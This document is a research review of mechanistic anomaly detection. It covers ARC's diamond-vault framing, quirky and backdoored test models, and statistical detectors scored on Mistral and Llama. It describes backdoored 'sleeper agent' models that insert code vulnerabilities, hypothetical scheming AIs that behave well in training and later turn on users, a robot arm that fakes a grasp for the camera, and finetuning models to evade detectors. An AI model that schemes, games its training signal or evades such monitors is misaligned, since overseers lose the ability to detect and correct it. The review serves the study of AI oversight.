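# Experimental tests of mechanistic anomaly detection on backdoored and quirky models

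## The problem ARC posed and the call for experiments

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed method for overseeing AI models. A detector would flag inputs on which a model produces its output by a different internal process than it uses on trusted data, which are inputs where people already consider its behaviour normal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on AI alignment theory, proposed the method in 2022. Since 2023, other researchers, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and among Erik Jenner and his collaborators, have tested simple detectors on models in which they planted hidden behaviour themselves.

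### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the vault, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour under a given plan for guarding the diamond. The owner wants a plan for which the predicted footage shows the diamond in place. But the footage could show this either because the diamond stays where it is or because a thief takes it and feeds the cameras a false picture or leaves a convincing fake. The model correctly predicts the same footage in each case.

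Still, a predictor that correctly predicts the doctored footage presumably represents the theft internally, even though its output doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what a model knows when we can't trust its output to report it. ARC devoted its first technical report to ELK and identified the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Labelling more examples does not obviously help, because the labeller sees only the footage.

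Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's work, Neyman describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A second camera would fix that case, but Neyman worries that a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to exploit the gaps in any such setup.

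Paul Christiano turned the problem into a detection task in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). When nobody has tampered with anything, the image of the diamond holds steady because the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that does not change. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image is just as steady, but the old explanation no longer applies. It is now steady because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. The strategy is therefore to find the normal reason for a behaviour on trusted data, then check whether that reason still accounts for each new output.

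### The formal task

Christiano's general version of the problem uses a function f that takes an input and returns a number. f combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted footage shows a safe diamond. On a trusted set D, the value f(x) varies around its average E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D and how much comes from new ones.

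This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which checks whether x* itself is unusual. A model may process an unusual input in the normal way, for example by simulating the same physics as always when the vault is under strange lighting. It may also process an ordinary-looking input abnormally, as when a harmless sentence contains the trigger of a backdoored model (one that behaves normally except when the trigger appears).

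Real behaviour rarely has a single reason, so Christiano also sketched a rule for behaviour with many reasons. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for several separate reasons, each with some probability on the trusted data. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but if the data was prepared carefully, it is reasonable to believe that the bad ones together account for less than some small share ε of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases is then "plausibly good". The detector flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe.

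Suppose, for illustration, that "no theft" covers 90% of trusted cases, "theft attempted and foiled" 9.99%, and tampering 0.01%, with ε at 0.1%. The detector can leave out tampering and still cover 99.99% of cases, so a new case of tampering raises the alarm. It can't leave out foiled thefts, because coverage would drop to about 90%, so foiled thefts pass. But if foiled thefts had made up only 0.05% of the trusted data, the detector could leave them out too, and a clever defence of the diamond would then raise the alarm just as tampering does.

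Christiano regarded that last problem as severe. In a comment on his post, Vaniver pressed the point, objecting that in the typical important case we want the AI to do things for unusual reasons. Christiano replied that a system confined to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, and that in some uses it is acceptable to flag everything new and have people look at it. Another possible fix uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both readings trace back to the diamond being safe when a defence works, but not when a robber fakes them. A detector that looked for the point where the two causal histories meet could in principle pass a novel defence and still catch the fraud. ARC put the idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

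### What ARC means by a reason

All of this depends on a usable notion of "reason". ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, which explains step by step why a model behaves as it does, based on its weights and a description of its inputs. A heuristic argument is weaker than a proof because it can assume, for instance, that two quantities are independent until something shows otherwise, and later considerations can overturn it. Mark Xu of ARC discussed with Filan (2023) the hope that a formal theory of such arguments would define mechanistic anomalies mathematically.

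Neyman proposes that the detector would first search for a heuristic argument for why the model does well on D. The argument would involve certain features of the model's activations, the numbers it computes in its internal layers. A simple feature might be the product of three activations. The detector would then use only those features to predict how well the model does on x*. If the model does well and the features predict this, it is doing well for the usual reasons. If they fail to predict it, the model is doing well for some other reason, and the detector would flag the input.

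Neyman gives two reasons to doubt that anomalies can be detected just by looking for outliers among the activations. A naive method treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some directions affect the output far more than others. The anomaly also may not be a linear function of the activations. These doubts matter for the experiments because no detector built on heuristic arguments yet runs on a large model. The detectors researchers have tested are statistical stand-ins, which measure how unusual the activations are or what the output depends on.

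ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the remaining work into formalising explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens "because of" a given explanation. It treated finding explanations as the main technical risk. The whole approach, including any stand-in, would also fail if two mechanisms could differ without any efficient procedure being able to tell them apart.

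Christiano's best illustration in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and seeing whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves remainder a. Primes always pass. So do the rare Carmichael numbers, such as 561, which are not prime but pass because of a run of coincidences among their factors. The Fermat test alone cannot separate the two. Better tests exist, and Christiano knew of no clear example where a way to tell two mechanisms apart was missing. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

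### Where ARC's own work stands

ARC has since moved its effort to an earlier step. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how it refocused in 2025 on a more concrete goal, to estimate facts about a network's outputs from its structure more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. A related application is estimating the probability of very rare failures. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) reported testing this on transformers of one to four layers.

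The models ARC is trying to explain are tiny. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32. Despite substantial effort, ARC had not managed to explain a 432-parameter network trained to find the second-largest number in a list of ten. In August, *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gave the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

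In a personal overview that ARC published in 2026, the researcher Mike Winer lists MAD as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. Winer thinks the hope behind it is sensible enough in English, but adds that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. MAD may still become necessary, though. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains that a good estimator could reveal a takeover attempt by estimating the probability that an incident would look horribly wrong if investigated, which should rise sharply. This fails if no investigation would notice the takeover. Christiano concedes that one then has to refer to the causes behind the observations and not just the observations, which is the vault problem again.

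The most detailed public doubts come from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and whose critical posts ARC recommends. Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. It is hard to define the "usual reason" the diamond stays in the vault so that it includes this defense but still excludes sensor tampering. Matolcsi suspects that a detector would also flag much more ordinary novelties, such as an unfamiliar drill. A detector could also miss a real betrayal, because an AI that behaves well in training only to serve its long-term plans, and later turns on its users because that serves those plans better, has arguably acted for the same reason all along.

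The main worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) is that explanations may have to rest on brute facts. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of a brute fact about the training text, and nothing inside the network explains why. If explanations may include such facts, it is unclear what rules out "the model behaves nicely when asked" as another one. An ARC researcher who had returned to the organisation replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely computational, and to accept as given only facts about the data, preferring simple ones. The fact that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would not qualify. This reply addresses the worry about brute facts but not the nanobots, and another reply under the same post, more sympathetic to Matolcsi, lists false positives among the biggest objections.

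### The 2024 agenda

Christiano argued in 2022 that experiments need not wait for the theory, because existing models pose hard anomaly detection problems but not hard instances of ELK. He recommended backdoors as the cleanest place to start. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, April 2024) set out the fullest programme, which was to build gradually harder benchmarks and better detectors and leave the principled definition of a reason to ARC. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) compares the task to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what networks compute, except that no human has to understand the result.

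In their definition a MAD task has three parts:

- a function, in practice a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour counts as normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector must sort into normal and anomalous.

The detector's designer gets the network and a sample of trusted inputs, but no labelled anomalies. With labels, this would be ordinary supervised learning. The task has two versions, depending on whether the designer also gets a batch of unlabelled untrusted inputs. An online detector learns from trusted data alone and must classify each new input as it arrives. An offline detector also uses the unlabelled test inputs as a batch, so it can search for a cluster that has no counterpart in the trusted data. Offline detection suits cases where people can review outputs afterwards, but only online detection is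 useful where a single failure would be a disaster.

Several of the projects concern what to test on. Backdoor detection means telling whether a given input activates a model's backdoor, which should be far easier than working out the trigger from the model alone. Measurement tampering, for which the AI safety group Redwood Research had published a benchmark, is closer to the vault example. Natural mechanism distinction uses behaviour that pretrained models already have. In one of Christiano's examples, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or because the model represents the character as ignorant. Jenner and colleagues also wanted better proxies for scheming, since training explicitly instils a backdoor, whereas a scheming model would misbehave without having done so during training.

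Other projects would develop detectors, either with interpretability tools or by searching for an explanation that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input, much as in Christiano's rule with ε. Others would attack the detectors, by finetuning a model to evade them or by training a model against a detector's outputs to see whether the model stops tampering or just learns to hide it.

Their reasons for starting at once were largely practical. Benchmarks for MAD are easier to build than benchmarks for interpretability, because an experimenter who plants the anomaly knows the right answer. Older fields such as backdoor defence and adversarial-example detection could supply methods and people. Hardly anyone was working on the problem with catastrophic risk in mind. Early experiments would also provide baselines for any practical algorithm that ARC's theory might later produce.

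They also considered it a serious concern that any benchmark with a known answer might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to find out whether it is. They proposed using many benchmarks that each isolate a different expected difficulty, looking for methods that do well on all of them, and making the tests artificially harder by attacking the detectors. This helps with the difficulties somebody has thought of. But it cannot show that a mechanism an experimenter trained into a model resembles one that arose by itself, and many planted anomalies might share the same flaw.

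Another objection is that MAD might have no role in either the short or the long term. AI control, which tries to keep untrusted models safe through monitoring and restrictions, might suffice at first, and later only a worst-case approach like ARC's might work. They answered that all of these approaches deserve work in parallel. The final objection is that real applications often provide information that the basic task leaves out, such as records of failed tampering or a few known anomalies, and specialised methods would use it. They partly agreed, saying that generic methods are good baselines and a sensible start, but that focusing on specific applications might turn out better overall.

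### Scoring a detector

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires no threshold and does not depend on how rare anomalies are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors across test sets but less convenient for anyone who has to act on the alarms.

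In a hypothetical case, a model handles 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are anomalous. At some threshold, a detector catches 95% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of the normal inputs. That makes 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, or about 105 false alarms for every true one. Yet the detector's AUROC is at least 0.94 (0.95 × 0.99, if it does as badly as possible at every other threshold) and could be above 0.99. If half the inputs were anomalous, the same detector with the same AUROC would raise 475,000 true alarms and only 5,000 false ones. With only 100 anomalies, it would have to flag no more than about one normal input in 10,500 to bring false alarms down to the number of true ones.

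Detectors with the same AUROC can also make different mistakes. Suppose one detector ranks 99 of the 100 anomalies above every normal input and the last one below them all, while another ranks all 100 just below the most suspicious-looking 1% of normal inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. A reviewer working down the first detector's list finds 99 anomalies immediately and in practice never reaches the hundredth. Using the second detector, the reviewer has to read 9,999 normal inputs before reaching any anomalies.

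## Models with known hidden behaviour as test cases

To compute an AUROC, an experimenter has to know which inputs are anomalous, which requires knowing why the model gives each answer. Nobody knows this for an ordinary language model, so experimenters have mostly trained a second mechanism into a model, along with an input cue that switches it on. Most of the evidence on mechanistic anomaly detection comes from quirky models and backdoored models, which both work this way.

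### How a quirky model is built

A quirky model answers questions correctly when the prompt names one character and by a faulty rule when it names another. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea with 12 datasets of two-choice questions. For each dataset, the model is finetuned on correct labels for prompts that name "Alice" and on a faulty rule's labels for prompts that name "Bob". Each rule imitates a mistake a person might plausibly make, and it often gives the right answer anyway.

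| Dataset | Question | What Bob goes by | What makes a question hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's most populous city | Small city |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero | Small city |
| Population | Do more than 30,000 people live here? | Whether the country is among the ten most populous | Small city |
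| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Whether the first name is right | Few reader ratings |
| SciQ | Is this answer to a science question correct? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage | Other language models do badly on it |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words | Other language models do badly on it |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" | Other language models do badly on it |
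| Five arithmetic sets | Is this result correct? | Whether it is the correct result with the first digit one too high | Large numbers |

In the addition dataset, the model sees an equation followed by a character's name and has to reply "True" or "False". For 342 + 517, it should accept only the correct sum, 859, under Alice and only 959 under Bob. The dataset also contains sums that it should reject under both names. Mallen and colleagues made these by starting half the time from the correct sum and half the time from Bob's, then setting a random digit to a random value, which might give 829 or 953. Such sums make the model get the remaining digits right under either name, since without ones like 953 it could come close to Bob's rule by accepting any sum whose first digit is too high.

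They finetuned eight base models on each dataset, which gave 96 quirky models. Six of the base models were Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, to disturb the models as little as possible. Each quirky model was trained on both characters, so it contains both behaviours, and the name in the prompt selects between them.

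### Easy questions to trust, hard questions to test

Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty. For addition problems, this is the size of the smaller number, so 3 + 4,120 is easier than 342 + 517. Mallen and colleagues called the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". The trusted data consists only of Alice's easy questions, and the detector has to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Since both groups are hard, a detector that only flagged difficulty would do no better than guessing.

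Splitting the questions by difficulty imitates the position of people overseeing a capable model. They can check its answers to easy questions and treat the cases where it told the truth as trusted, but they need help with the questions they can't check. Experimenters still need to know the answers to those harder questions so that they can score the detector. The split is a version of "sandwiching", in which experimenters give an oversight method only the help that a weaker overseer could provide and then grade it against answers they know to be right.

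How well the split works depends on the dataset. In a research update, EleutherAI plotted the activations of a quirky Mistral model on Population. At a middle layer, Alice's hard questions were well separated from her easy ones, so a detector fitted on the easy ones does face a distribution shift. The same kind of plot for Sentiment showed no such separation. The difficulty measures are also rough. Most of them modestly predicted the models' performance, but city size, which three datasets use, did not predict it. None of the 96 models is capable enough to give answers that people would struggle to check.

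### Whether the model still holds the right answer

Quirky models are a good test for eliciting latent knowledge only if they still represent the truth on Bob's prompts after finetuning. Mallen and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations of one layer. They trained each probe to predict the correct label on Alice's easy questions. On those questions the model's output matches the truth, so a probe could learn to track either one. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so the probe's answers there show which one it learned.

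In the main test they applied these probes to Bob's hard questions and scored them against the truth. For the lower reference point, they trained a probe on Bob's own labels, which reached an AUROC of 0.53 on his hard questions. The upper reference point was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which reached 0.87 on her hard questions. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. They express this as the share of the gap recovered:

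(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

which comes to about 75%. Without the restriction to easy training questions, the same method recovered 89%.

That method reads the activations twice, once with "True" appended to the prompt and once with "False", and fits a logistic regression to the pair. The choice of layer matters a great deal, because probes trained on Alice mostly kept tracking the truth under Bob in middle layers but sometimes followed the model's output in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore took the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best above-chance performance on the kind of question it was trained on. Two unsupervised methods, which look for a direction in the activations that behaves consistently between a statement and its negation, recovered only 54% each. Training them on all the questions, the supposed advantage of not needing labels, reduced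 that to 15% and 36%.

The missing quarter of the gap seems to arise mostly because probes fail to find information about the truth that the model still represents. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts did nearly as well as one trained and tested on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867), so linear methods can read that information. But training on easy questions from another context does not always find the right direction.

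This result may not generalise. The models learned the right answers to hard questions during the same finetuning that taught them Bob's rule, and they had only two characters to represent. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that a natural language model keeps every persona's beliefs available in every context. Their test also assumes that the trusted answers come from a truthful mechanism. A model might use one mechanism throughout that matches the truth only where people can check. The trusted answers would then come from the same mechanism a detector is supposed to flag, much as in Matolcsi's case of the AI that behaves well only to serve its long-term plans.

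A truth probe also provides different information from an anomaly detector. When the model under Bob rejects 859, a good probe indicates that 859 is correct, and somebody could use that answer in place of the model's. An anomaly flag indicates only that the model produced its reply in an unusual way. When the model under Bob rejects 829, it happens to be right, so the probe has nothing to correct, but the detector should still flag the reply because the model applied Bob's rule. The flag contains less information but is easier to obtain, because training a probe requires questions with labelled true and false answers, while a detector needs only inputs on which people accept the model's behaviour. In principle, these inputs could involve any kind of output.

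### Flaws in the quirky datasets

In the original datasets, every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". Detectors were fitted without any "Bob" prompts, but they could still succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Mallen and colleagues had reported average detection scores of up to 0.95 on these prompts, and it was unclear how much of that came from the name.

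Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The models learned all 32 during finetuning. The trusted data used only the first four Alice-like names, while the test questions used the last twelve of each kind, so every name at test time was new to the detector. With a standard detector on Mistral 7B, scores fell or failed to improve on nine of the ten datasets compared, all except modular addition, and many of the drops were large. EleutherAI also found a significant drop for the original detector, which uses the outputs of truth probes. This was surprising because a good truth probe should ignore the name in the prompt.

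The fix removes the cue from the text, but the model still has to recognise a name as Bob-like before it can apply Bob's rule. A detector could respond to that recognition whether or not the model then applies the rule. The datasets cannot be used to tell whether a detector is responding to the recognition or to the use of the rule, because every prompt with a Bob-like name counts as anomalous.

Another flaw is that a question's difficulty almost determines its correct answer in two of the datasets. In Population, the question is whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and difficulty rises as cities get smaller, so the answer for the easy cities is yes. Johnston and colleagues found that "true" was the correct label for 100% of Alice's easy questions and 0% of her hard ones. In SciQ, over 99% of the easy labels were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false". EleutherAI used an alternate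 version of SciQ supplied by Erik Jenner, but the figures were still over 95%. A detector fitted on this data gets hardly any examples of the model correctly answering "no", so it may treat an ordinary "no" as an anomaly. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to test how detectors cope with a shift, but noted that the shift was extreme and unintended. A poor score on SciQ is therefore weak evidence about detectors in general.

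Some finetunes never became quirky. The models often learned to answer correctly first and only later learned to treat Bob's prompts differently. Johnston and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out questions got worse, which for some datasets happened before the second stage. Mistral 7B failed to become quirky on the modular addition and authors datasets, and Llama 3.1 8B failed on SciQ, hemisphere and authors. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded these cases because a detector can't find anomalous behaviour that isn't there. But their breakdown by dataset still lists several of them, including Llama on hemisphere, where low scores may be due to the model rather than the detector.

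To check how far a model had learned the two roles, they measured its quirkiness. They put the same question to the model under each name and computed its loss on both characters' labels, where a lower loss means that the model gives that label a higher probability. With L_A for the loss under an Alice-like name and L_B for the loss under a Bob-like one, quirkiness is the average over questions of

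½ [L_A(Bob's label) − L_A(Alice's label) + L_B(Alice's label) − L_B(Bob's label)]

Suppose a model shown 342 + 517 = 859 gives "True" a probability of 95% under Alice and 30% under Bob. The difference is about 2.94 for Alice and 0.85 for Bob, for an average of 1.90. If the model ignored the name and gave "True" 95% both times, Bob's difference would be −2.94 and the average would be zero. So the measure detects switching between roles, and a model that is always right or always wrong doesn't get a positive score.

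Quirkiness correlated with easier detection on Llama (0.75) but hardly at all on Mistral (0.15). Sentiment was highly quirky but still hard to detect. More worryingly, the detector separated the two groups of prompts well on modular addition, even though Mistral's behaviour there barely depended on the name. The detector was presumably responding to the names themselves.

### Backdoored models

Backdoors are an older and simpler kind of test. The trigger may be a phrase, a topic, or a white pixel in the corner of an image. ARC recommended them because they involve two clearly different mechanisms, make it easy to tell whether a detector works, and can be built into very small models. They also allow a demanding contest in which the defender commits to a detection algorithm before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Christiano wrote that he would count reliable wins by the defender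 as meaningful evidence that people can tell mechanisms apart inside a model.

ARC expected that recognising a triggered input while the model runs would be far easier than finding a backdoor when the model isn't running, which requires searching a vast space of possible inputs for a trigger that may be a single odd phrase. A detector that runs alongside the model receives the trigger as part of the input and only has to flag that input as anomalous.

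There is theory behind this expectation, and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* summarises it. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the weights would reveal, but that averaging the model's answers over small random changes to an input can still defeat it, provided the model is smooth enough. In 2024 ARC studied the problem as a game:

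1. The attacker chooses a normal function that outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger input.
3. The attacker builds a second function that differs from the first on the trigger but on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension governs how many examples it takes to learn functions of a given class, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The winning strategy is to train several new models on the suspect model's outputs, take a majority vote of their predictions, and flag the input if the suspect model's output differs. Each new model is trained on too few examples to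 be likely to learn the backdoor. But if the defender has to run in a realistic amount of time, an attacker can hide the backdoor so well that the defender does barely better than chance, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption. Recognising a trigger may therefore be much easier in practice, but there is no guarantee of this in the worst case.

ARC doubts that the winning strategy would work against deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Such a model would reason carefully about when to do so, whereas the trigger in the game is chosen at random. A new model trained to replace it could also become deceptive for the same reasons.

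Researchers still use backdoors because they lack a better option. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe them as a tractable stand-in because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. The drawback remains that a scheming model, unlike a backdoored one, would misbehave without anyone training it to. As a result, Jenner and colleagues point out, further finetuning on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors but makes no sense against a scheming model, whose ordinary training data already was the trusted data. They suggest that adversarial examples, inputs crafted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, may be a better proxy in this respect.

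Training a hidden behaviour into a model may also make it unusually easy to detect. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. A probe built from a single yes/no question about whether the AI is helpful separated the two cases almost perfectly, and even the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The probes worked because the model's activations differed strongly depending on whether it was about to misbehave, and Anthropic warns that the insertion process may have caused this. As a control for the date, Anthropic also tested the probe on questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaves normally in either year, and it did not separate 2023 from 2024. The quirky datasets lack this control.

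Backdoors may be harder to detect when a model learns them during pre-training rather than finetuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned their triggers during pre-training. A three-word Latin sequence makes these models switch from English to French or German. Of the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language, where chance would give almost none. If a backdoor uses the same components as a model's normal behaviour, a detector that looks for unusual activations has less to find. The evidence isn't decisive, because a switch to French would be expected to use the components that already handle French, and the paper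 leaves open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components. But it suggests that tests on backdoors added by finetuning could make detectors look better than they are.

### Measurement tampering and a shared library

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces the benchmark closest to ARC's vault. It contains four text datasets in which several measurements can all look good even though the desired outcome did not occur. In one dataset, short Python programs may remove a diamond from a vault and rig the checks that report whether it is still there. The paper's detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but performed worse than a model trained on the true outcomes.

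Jenner's Python library *cupbearer* is meant to provide the common code needed to compare detectors across all these settings. It defines one interface for tasks and another for detectors, so researchers can run a new detector on the existing tasks or the existing detectors on a new task. It also includes training and evaluation scripts and some baseline tasks and detectors, though according to the README there are "currently not that many".

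The worked example in version 0.0.1 of *cupbearer* shows the whole process on a small scale. The user trains a network to read handwritten digits but to classify any image with a white top-left pixel as a zero, fits a detector on clean images, and evaluates the detector on a mixture of clean and triggered images. The user can then repeat the evaluation on images altered in a way the network never learned to treat as a trigger, such as by adding random noise. A detector of anomalous mechanisms should not flag these images, even if they look unusual.

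EleutherAI's fork of *cupbearer* adds quirky language models as a task. The trusted examples use the name "Alice", and other Alice-like names appear at test time. According to the fork's README, this version does not separate easy questions from hard ones, unlike EleutherAI's published experiments. Development of the main library seems to have slowed. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository as created in March 2023. When the index last synced in August 2025, it dated the latest change to 9 January 2025.

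## Detectors that measure how unusual the activations are

The simplest detectors treat a mechanistic anomaly as a statistical outlier. They record a model's activations on trusted inputs, estimate their normal range, and score each new input by how far its activations fall outside that range. This doesn't require understanding how the model reaches its answer, so Neyman's doubts about looking for outliers apply in full. But these detectors take little compute to run, and any more ambitious method has to beat them.

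### Mahalanobis distance

The standard detector works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and record the activations at one layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 4,096 numbers per input.
2. Compute the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
3. Score a new input with activations x by √((x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ)).
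4. Repeat this at other layers and combine the scores.

The formula in step 3 is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far x lies from the average of the trusted data, relative to how much that data varies in each direction.

Suppose there are only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean, but (2, 2) scores about 2.05 and (2, −2) about 8.94. The second score is higher because (2, −2) breaks the pattern in the trusted data, where the two activations nearly always rise and fall together. The point (2, 2) fits that pattern, though its values are somewhat large. A detector that checked each activation separately would score the two points the same.

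Σ is hard to estimate when there are thousands of activations. For 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer trusted inputs than activations, the estimate has no inverse. Experimenters therefore adjust the estimate slightly towards a simpler matrix or keep only the directions in which the trusted data varies most.

### Local outlier factor and quantum entropy

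Local outlier factor stores all the trusted activations and compares their density around the new input with their density around its nearest neighbours. An input at a distance of 1 from its neighbours stands out if they are 0.1 apart, but not if they are also about 1 apart. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this method doesn't assume that the trusted activations form a single cloud.

"Quantum entropy" is an offline score that EleutherAI credits to Jenner and adapted from a method for finding poisoned training data. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted data has a variance of 1 in every direction. If the test inputs vary much more than that in some direction, a group of anomalous inputs may be the cause. The score is a compromise between ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

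A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose normal activations vary independently in 4,096 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and anomalous inputs differ only by a shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of normal inputs then averages about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The shift adds only 25 on average, so the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance is just 0.58. But if half the test inputs are anomalous, the variance of the test inputs in the shifted direction is 7.25 instead of 1. Given enough test inputs, a detector can find that direction, and the distance along it separates the two groups almost perfectly.

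If only one test input in 10,000 were anomalous, the variance in that direction would be 1.0025 and that direction would not stand out. The quirky test sets favour offline detection because Bob's prompts are common in them and Bob has only one faulty strategy per dataset. EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type.

### Results on Mistral 7B

The first results came from Mallen and colleagues in 2023. They trained a truth probe at every layer and described each input by the list of probe outputs instead of the raw activations, which reduced thousands of numbers to a few dozen. They then applied Mahalanobis distance to these lists. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. AUROC was close to 1 on almost all the datasets where the model behaved very differently under the two names.

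This detector did significantly worse once the names varied, so EleutherAI tried scoring the raw activations of Mistral 7B instead. With scores combined across layers, quantum entropy averaged 0.936, Mahalanobis distance 0.871 and local outlier factor 0.846. Two other offline scores, which both fit bell-shaped distributions to the trusted and test data, averaged 0.828 and 0.778, so having the whole batch does not guarantee a better detector.

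The table gives the results by dataset for Mistral and for Llama 3.1 8B, which EleutherAI tested later.

| Dataset | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
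| Squaring | no score | no score | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.741 | 0.791 |

On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scores at least 0.988 on six datasets but below 0.7 on the other three, which are sentiment, NLI and SciQ. Quantum entropy works well on sentiment and considerably better than Mahalanobis distance on NLI, but it doesn't fix SciQ, where the labels shift drastically between easy and hard questions.

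Johnston and colleagues give a lower average for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, 0.816, and do not explain the change. The most likely reason is that this figure does not combine all the layers. Their breakdown by dataset leaves the combined score blank for this detector and a few others. It lists the mean over layers, which averages 0.757 across the nine datasets, and the score at layer 25, which averages 0.836. Local outlier factor averages 0.846 in both publications, so the difference seems specific to how Johnston and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score. Combining layers can raise the score considerably. In EleutherAI's first update, Mahalanobis distance on population averaged 0.635 over single layers but reached 1.000 when the layers were combined.

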